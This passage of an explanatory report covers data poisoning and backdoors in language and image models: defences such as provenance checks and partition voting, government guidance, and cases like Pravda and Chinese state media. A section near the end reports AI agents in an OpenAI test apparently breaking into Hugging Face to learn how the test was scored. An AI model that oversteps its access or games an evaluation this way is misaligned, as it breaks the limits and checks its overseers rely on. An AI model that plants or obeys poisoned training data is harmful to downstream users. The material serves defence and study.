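| Hash | Fails to match, if the shop has the original hash | Matches, because the page never changed | Matches |
| Digital signature | Invalid, unless the attacker also has the private key | Usually missing, and valid if the attacker signs the page | Valid |
| Provenance record | Shows whether the shop downloaded the old or the new file | Gives an address and a date, but no motive | Names the vendor, and perhaps the worker |
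| Zero-trust access | Protects the shop's copy only after the download | Lets the crawler save the page as usual | Lets the vendor add data, but not change anyone else's |

Hashes and signatures work well against the replaced dataset because an approved version existed before the attack. The kettle page has no approved version, so the shop needs to check it against outside evidence, such as the manufacturer's manual.

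The vendor's valid signature could do harm if the shop's staff skip their own checks because of it. It helps later, because the vendor cannot plausibly deny having sent the file. If the vendor also supplied a code number for each worker, the shop could find everything the dishonest worker wrote without learning anyone's name. Without the codes, it would have to suspect all 5,000 conversations.

### What governments recommend

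The joint guidance covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want buyers to consider requiring anyone who supplies a dataset or pretrained model to certify formally that it is free from known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poison could honestly sign such a certificate, so it is worth little without a description of the checks behind it. The agencies also ask suppliers to provide this evidence where possible, for example test results for their filters.

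Web crawls are harder to protect because no curator has approved an original version of each page that a developer could hash. One proposed safeguard is to look for agreement between sources. A developer might use a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to plant it on many sites. This is sensible for common subjects, but for rare ones it may discard nearly all the good data. Many websites also copy from each other, so a false statement in Wikipedia could soon appear to have plenty of independent support.

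To counter maliciously modified data, the agencies recommend filtering the data before every round of training, including with outlier detection, and combining the answers of several models. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if those are few. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely weakened some backdoors, so the advice to add clean data seems to suit false facts better than hidden triggers.

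The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. The rule may help with crude attacks, but one of the agencies' own examples of drift is an abrupt change, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. The rule also doesn't help against a slow attacker or a dormant backdoor.

Vassilev and colleagues give similar advice but more warnings in a taxonomy that NIST (2025) published two months before the joint guidance. They recommend access controls, data sanitisation and checks of provenance and integrity to reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, but do not claim that these prevent it. They also note that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and the joint guidance is also advisory.

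### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this advice law for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit decisions and education. Their developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. The same clause covers pretrained components, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model cannot ignore where that model came from.

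The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has delayed it. It now begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It begins on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. One reason for the delay, according to the Council of the European Union, was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. Without them, a developer has little guidance on which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

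The European Union's amending law also lets the Commission limit Article 15 for some products if other product-safety law protects people at least as well. Another provision requires suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and help they will give the developer of a high-risk system. It does not mention datasets by name, and it exempts most free, open-source components. A developer who relies on a volunteer's public dataset may therefore be required to guard against poisoning without having any right to the volunteer's records.

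### Outvoting the poison

Filters are meant to remove poison before training, and scanners check for its effects afterwards. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes another group of defences, which act during training to reduce the poison's influence. Some of these don't need to identify bad examples.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a safeguard with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote on every answer. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group using only the example itself, such as the sum of a picture's pixel values. An attacker who inserts one example therefore changes only one group and one model. Levine and Feizi also fixed the order of the examples and the random choices in training, so that an unchanged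 group always produces the same model.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that an email is legitimate. In the worst case, a single poisoned example completely controls the model that trains on it and switches its vote, which narrows the lead by 2. After 19 insertions, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the email is still legitimate. A twentieth could produce a tie. If the winning answer has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>2</sub>, the number of insertions that cannot change the result, however the developer breaks ties, is:

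$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If the attacker alters an existing example instead of adding one, the example may move to another group, so each alteration counts as two changes. The guarantee applies to one email at a time. For another email, on which the models split 52 to 48, it could cover only one insertion.

Using more models allows a larger lead, but leaves each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a guaranteed correct answer.

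| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as most answers were already wrong |

Digits are so easy to classify that 20 examples per model are enough for a good vote. CIFAR-10's pictures are more varied, and adding models soon made the guarantee worse. Levine and Feizi did much better when they assumed that an attacker could change only the labels. Every model could then learn from all the pictures, and 1,000 models withstood 392 changed labels with 89.0% accuracy. This version would suit a company that trusts its photographs but not its labelers.

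The winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, which would require more than 500 models even if they all agreed. Dividing Dolma 3 among 501 models would give each about 12 billion tokens, as much text as Souly and colleagues used for each of their 600-million-parameter models. Training them need not take more computation than training one large model, since each document is used once. But the method is impractical for large-scale pretraining because the models would be much weaker than Olmo 3, and the developer would have to run all 501 to produce each word.

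The guarantee is also very conservative, because it assumes that one document can control a model, which is rarely true. In the gibberish experiment, even 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor in a model trained on 12 billion tokens. If that held for all 501 models, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents to control a majority of them, though nobody has tested this.

A much better guarantee may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples to answer correctly, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If this unproved claim is right, Deep Partition Aggregation and a later version, Finite Aggregation, are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use that learning method.

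Fine-tuning is a more promising use. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model to train them to choose the right software tool for a request. The copies then voted on which tool to use. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the vote. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But on a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies side by side would remove most of the delay but require far more hardware.

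All 500 copies began as the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and they list backdoors with triggers as an open problem. In a separate test of practical attacks, they poisoned 10% of a dataset, far more than any guarantee would cover. Voting among 20 models still reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

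NIST's taxonomy mentions differential privacy as another defence of this kind. It adds randomness to training so that no single example can affect the result much. In its simplest form, it ensures that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e<sup>ε</sup>*, where *ε* is a number the developer chooses. Changing *k* examples multiplies it by at most *e<sup>kε</sup>*. If *ε* is 0.1, ten poisoned examples can make a bad outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. For 250 examples, the limit is about 72 billion times, which is too high to offer any protection. A smaller *ε* lowers the limit but requires more randomness, which usually makes the model less accurate.

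Neither defence shows the developer that an attack took place. If poisoned data changes a vote from 70–30 to 60–40, the customer still gets the right answer, so nobody has a reason to look for the attacker.

### Recovering after an attack

Suppose the shop discovers in March that the vendor's dishonest worker has been writing conversations since January. It can quarantine those conversations, keeping them for investigators but excluding them from training. This takes minutes if the shop has a good provenance record, but otherwise it may have to quarantine everything the vendor has sent. Either way, it has to replace the current model.

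If the shop saved its December model, it can put that version back into service the same day. It loses three months of improvements, and the old model is clean only if the worker didn't start before January. Saved versions help less when the poison is in a pretraining corpus. If 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions, training will on average reach the first of them after 0.4% of the run, so nearly every version that is good enough to use will have been trained on some of them.

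The shop can then retrain without the quarantined data. For a given model, the cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the shop fine-tunes on 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, repeating the pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens would cost about 118,000 times as much. The shop can easily afford to fine-tune a fresh copy of Olmo 3, but if the poison is in Olmo 3 itself, the shop will probably have to choose another model or wait for the Allen Institute to act.

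Further training on clean data is cheaper than retraining from scratch. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), this completely removed a backdoor triggered by headlines about future events, but it does not work against every attack. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may be unable to tell whether the backdoor is gone.

A smaller, carefully chosen dataset makes all of this easier. One person who spent two minutes on each of 10,000 conversations could read them all in about two months, and the shop would have fewer suppliers to investigate and less data to retrain on. The reader would still miss poison that looks harmless, and with fewer examples to learn from, the model might handle unusual requests badly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot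 check it properly. The shop can follow that advice when it chooses its own conversations, but its assistant is built on Olmo 3, which was trained mostly on web-crawled data.

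## Has poisoning happened outside the laboratory, and would anyone know?

People have tried to poison the data of working systems. Google has described repeated attempts against Gmail's spam filter, and some artists now alter their pictures to make them bad training data for image generators. But as of early October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an attacker had covertly poisoned a major language model.

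Reports of real poisoning often claim more than their evidence supports. A complete case shows that someone supplied or altered data on purpose, that a developer trained on the data, that the model's behaviour changed, and that the data caused the change. Researchers who run an experiment know all four because they planted the data and trained the model themselves. People who study a commercial model from outside can often establish only the first.

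### Gmail, VirusTotal and Tay

Gmail users can mark messages as spam or not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Bursztein of Google described in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

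Google probably noticed these attempts because of their size. Spammers need many false reports to outweigh honest users' reports, and a sudden surge shows up on a graph. The account comes from Google, which held the records, so it is good evidence that the attacks took place and were aimed at the filter's training. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Bursztein gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result.

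He recommends that developers limit how much any small group of users contributes to the training data, compare each new version of a model with the previous one on the same messages, and refuse to release a version that fails a fixed set of test examples. All three safeguards work best against large attacks. A spammer who wanted the filter to accept mail from one obscure sender might need only a few reports and change few of the filter's decisions.

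The second early case concerns VirusTotal, the file-sharing service from which many malware detectors take their labels. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. According to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, they found that somebody had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had identical compile times (when source code is turned into a runnable file). They were altered copies of a single original, and some couldn't run at all.

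According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an earlier version of the entry, several antivirus vendors still began to classify the files as ransomware, and the samples poisoned the data that models used to recognise the family. The vendors' labels suggest that the files reached their systems. But ATLAS lists no published source for the case and names no culprit, and its summary gives no measurements of a model before and after the poisoning. Whoever made the copies may have wanted to damage the detectors or may only have been experimenting.

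Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the most famous case and perhaps the hardest to classify. According to MITRE, a coordinated campaign encouraged users to send Tay abusive messages, Tay began to write similar messages to other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. People could see the change without a detector because Tay's posts were public.

It is less clear whether the abuse changed what Tay had learned. Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*. Many people suspected that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. A program that only repeats a phrase on request has not been trained on it, so some of the most offensive messages may have involved no poisoning.

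Later summaries sometimes mix such cases with experiments. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four examples. Two are Tay and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. The other two are research demonstrations, one with medical data about the drug warfarin and the other by Carlini and colleagues, whose tests left Wikipedia and the public version of LAION-400M unchanged. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*, in a copy of the ATLAS catalogue, accordingly classes their work as an exercise, not an incident. That leaves Pravda as the main candidate for an attack on language models.

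### The Pravda network

The Pravda websites (which have no connection with the Russian newspaper) mostly republish and translate material from pro-Kremlin sources. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers had to decide how to handle such material, reports that the network had more than 190 websites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone.

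Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected that so much text was meant for machines. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they called the practice "LLM (large language model) grooming", but wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but doesn't establish what Pravda's operators intended.

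*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

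*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes this reading. It objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and did not separate answers that endorsed a claim from answers that mentioned it as disinformation.

For their own audit, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. They asked from Manchester and from Bern, with four separate sessions for each chatbot in each city, and so collected 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported a false claim. Another measure, the number of answers that referred to a Pravda website, depended heavily on the kind of question:

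| Questions | Answers | Answers that referred to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Three about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five about very specific claims found in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Only four of the 34 answers in the last column used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Most of the others included a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented Pravda as one side in conflicting reports.

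Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If someone asks about an invented biological laboratory in Armenia, a Pravda article may be the only page about it. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced references to Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions.

Their figures are a good reason to doubt that ordinary users often meet Pravda's claims, but a weaker reason to rule out manipulation. Poison works best where a model has little else to learn from, as with the small company that only four legitimate emails mentioned. A deliberate campaign could therefore produce the same pattern as a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but think it unlikely here because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered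 the subject.

### Learned in training or found by searching

Both audits measured what chatbots repeat, which can differ from what their models learned in training. When a chatbot searches the web, a program finds relevant pages and adds their text to the model's input along with the user's question. The model can then repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. Its parameters don't change, and the error may disappear as soon as the search engine drops the page. If the model learned the claim in training, removing the page won't correct the model.

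Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning what the chatbots find by searching. Gizmodo, reporting on the same audit, wrote that the 3.6 million articles have become part of the ten largest AI models, but the audit's published percentages don't support that. When a chatbot cites a specific Pravda article, that is fairly strong evidence that it found the article by searching, although the model may also have learned the same claim in training.

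An auditor can separate what a model learned in training from what came from a search. One way is to switch off the search function and ask the same questions again. Another is to ask about a claim that first appeared after the model's training data ended, which could reach the answer only through a search. Alyukov and colleagues used the standard web versions of chatbots connected to search engines, because they wanted to see what an ordinary user would see. Their 5% therefore combines both sources.

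Better evidence about training comes from the data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports Pravda articles in Common Crawl and "further signs" that language models ingested them. The network's content could also reach models indirectly through Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found articles that cite the network's websites.

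An article in Common Crawl is available to developers but may never reach a model. For Dolma 3, the Allen Institute kept only about one in 80 of the documents it had extracted from the archive. Filters that remove near copies may also remove articles that Pravda has copied, although they will not match a translation to the original.

Some developers have deliberately removed the network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda sites and websites under European Union sanctions, and also filtered Russian-language text by subject. As far as its developers knew, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda this way before. If so, the developers of earlier models built from the same archives relied on general quality filters to keep Pravda out.

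For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers judged 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of websites missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream websites carried those narratives too. The best language model tested as a detector scored 0.73 on a measure that combines missed items with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Smaller models often misclassified pages that discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

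There is therefore strong evidence that Pravda is a large coordinated campaign, reasonable evidence that its content is present in raw training material, and weak evidence that it has lastingly changed a commercial model. Government analysts and researchers uncovered the network by studying its websites, not by noticing a change in a model.

### State media in training data

The most complete evidence that coordinated text has influenced commercial models concerns openly published news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a series of six studies in *Nature*, traced Chinese state media from the training data to the models' answers.

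They began with more than 700,000 articles that they knew the state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that other research had traced to central government scripts, and the rest came from an official news app. They then searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language portion and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

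Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread to websites where a reader would have had no particular reason to suspect a government author. Without the original articles for comparison, a developer might have mistaken them for ordinary Chinese text.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. They selected 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave a model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. Models can usually do this only with text they have seen in training. Commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete the state-media phrases at substantially higher rates.

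To test whether such text could change a model's answers, the team further pretrained Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about the Chinese government were more favourable than the original model's. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect. The experiment probably overstates the effect that the same number of articles would have in an ordinary training run, where they would be mixed with far more Chinese text.

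The last link, to commercial models, is the least certain. Human judges who did not know why the answers were in different languages compared replies to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese reply more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to Waight and colleagues' summary of the project. This could partly be because people writing in Chinese are generally kinder to China than people writing in English. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free, but that is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues accept that no single result is decisive, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains all six together.

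They describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning, except that it doesn't require intent, and they believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote the articles to persuade its citizens, and developers later collected them, so this shouldn't count as a confirmed attack. It does show that large amounts of coordinated text can get through commercial developers' filters, and researchers needed a large reference collection to establish even that. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in another large web corpus, which may make similar work possible elsewhere.

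### Poisoning as protest

Some people who poison data want others to know about it. Nightshade is a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024 for artists whose work companies use without permission. It alters pictures so slightly that people hardly notice, but a model trained on them may learn to associate a word with the wrong image. Its creators, Shan and colleagues, reported in *Nightshade* (2023) that fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the results for a chosen word in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that paying artists would be cheaper.

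Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a more radical aim. Its anonymous organisers told The Register that month that they regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They ask website owners to help feed corrupted material, mainly computer code with subtle errors, to the programs that collect training data. They also said that some of them worked for large American AI companies, which The Register could not verify.

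Many supporters of such projects hope that less reliable models will discourage companies from taking creative work or building ever larger systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini to make* sympathises with the complaint but objects to the method. Large companies filter their data heavily, so the damage may fall on narrower systems with fewer checks, such as those used by hospitals and banks, whose users had no say in how technology companies treat artists. If the poison works, it also adds to the false information that critics of AI already complain about.

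Publicity also helps defenders, because anyone can run Nightshade on thousands of pictures and train a detector on the results. SAGE was hard to use because it needed confirmed examples of the poison, and a public tool can produce them. Foerster and colleagues did something like this in *LightShed* (2025) and reported that their detector recognised Nightshade's pictures 99.98% of the time. Developers can filter out some of Poison Fountain's faulty code by running it and discarding programs that fail their tests, though tests will not find every subtle error.

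No public evidence shows that either project has damaged a deployed model. Nightshade's results come from its creators' experiments, and download counts don't show how many altered pictures survived a company's filters. Even though the attacks are public knowledge, outsiders can't tell whether they failed or had effects that nobody has measured. Companies could find out by searching their training data for the altered material and comparing models trained with and without it, but they have little reason to publish the results.

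### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, the website where the online shop found its free dataset. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, five days after it began, and four days later OpenAI found that AI agents from one of its own tests had probably carried it out. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

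METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. The incident is not a known case of poisoning, but an intruder in such a place might have altered datasets that thousands of developers download.

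An investigator can check whether a dataset on Hugging Face has been changed by comparing its file hashes with those of earlier versions, because Hugging Face keeps each dataset's version history and many users have their own earlier copies. If a file has changed, the investigator can find the altered lines and ask whether the owner made the change.

The same check would pass a dataset that its owner had poisoned before uploading it, and there would be no intrusion to prompt anyone to run the check. The quick response to the July attack is therefore reassuring about tampering, but it gives little idea of how quickly anyone would notice a harmful contribution.

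### Why there are no confirmed covert cases

Covert attacks on major language models might be rare, they might usually fail, or they might succeed without anyone noticing. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Explanation | What investigators should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | Little planted text even in raw web archives, and attackers who prefer other methods | Many planted pages in old archives |
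| Attacks fail | Planted text in raw archives, but little of it in filtered data or no effect on finished models | Finished models that respond to triggers from planted pages |
| Attacks go unseen | Cases that emerge late, through accidents, confessions or new detection methods | Thorough searches of many older models that find nothing |

There are good reasons why attacks might be rare. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can publish a page and hope the chatbot finds it in a search the next day. Someone who tries to poison a model has to wait months for a training run that may not include the page, and can't easily tell in advance whether the attack will work. Alyukov and colleagues also point out that malicious groups routinely use AI for simpler tasks, such as writing phishing messages.

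There is little direct evidence that poisoning is rare. Carlini and colleagues reported no sign that anyone had used their web-scale attacks, but they could check only a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains. If attackers had used 100 of the 4.1 million, a random sample of 4,000 domains would miss all 100 about nine times out of ten. The cases of Gmail and Pravda suggest that groups with an obvious motive do try to influence automated systems.

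Crude attacks may plausibly fail. Filtering and removing copies discard most of the web, and in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, later fine-tuning largely erased the preferences that planted comments had produced. Pravda roughly fits this so far, since researchers have found its articles in Common Crawl but have not shown a lasting effect on a commercial model. However, the Chinese state-media studies suggest that a large body of coordinated text can survive all of these steps. Small backdoors are harder to judge. The 250-document experiment showed that a few documents can be enough, but those documents were certain to be in the corpus.

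The known attacks seem to have been easy to see. The Gmail spammers sent floods of reports, the VirusTotal files had identical compile times, Tay wrote in public, Pravda published millions of articles, and the protesters announced themselves. We would expect this pattern if quiet attacks escape notice, but also if they don't happen.

How much the absence of cases matters depends on the chance that a successful attack would become public. Let that chance be *d*, and suppose that there have been *N* successful attacks, each with the same independent chance of discovery. The probability that none has become public is:

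$$P(\text{no confirmed case}) = (1-d)^N$$

Let *d* be the chance that a successful attack is publicly confirmed. If *d* is 50%, five successful attacks would leave only a 3% chance of no confirmed case, so the lack of confirmed cases would be good evidence that there have been very few attacks. If *d* is 1%, even 100 successful attacks would leave a 37% chance of no confirmed case. For an attack to be confirmed, somebody must notice the bad behaviour, trace it to deliberately planted data and publish the finding. If each of these steps happens one time in four, *d* is about 1.6%.

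Those probabilities are invented, and the true value surely varies from attack to attack. If an attack made a popular chatbot write gibberish, the gibberish would probably become public within days, although its cause might not. A backdoor triggered only by one company's name might stay hidden for as long as the model is in use. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore much better evidence against large, disruptive attacks than against small ones.

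Developers could estimate part of *d* directly. One team could secretly add 50 sets of harmless marked examples to a dataset, and another could try to find them with its usual methods. Finding 45 would make it harder to believe that similar real attacks often go unseen, while finding only two would show that the company's record of no detected attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. The result would apply only to the kinds of poison that the first team thought to plant.

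Researchers could also run new scanners, such as Microsoft's, on old models. Thousands of open-weight models are available, and their developers can't clean the copies that people have already downloaded. Scanning these models might reveal a real backdoor. It might also reveal phrases that change a model's behaviour for innocent reasons, and investigators would then need the original training data to tell the difference.
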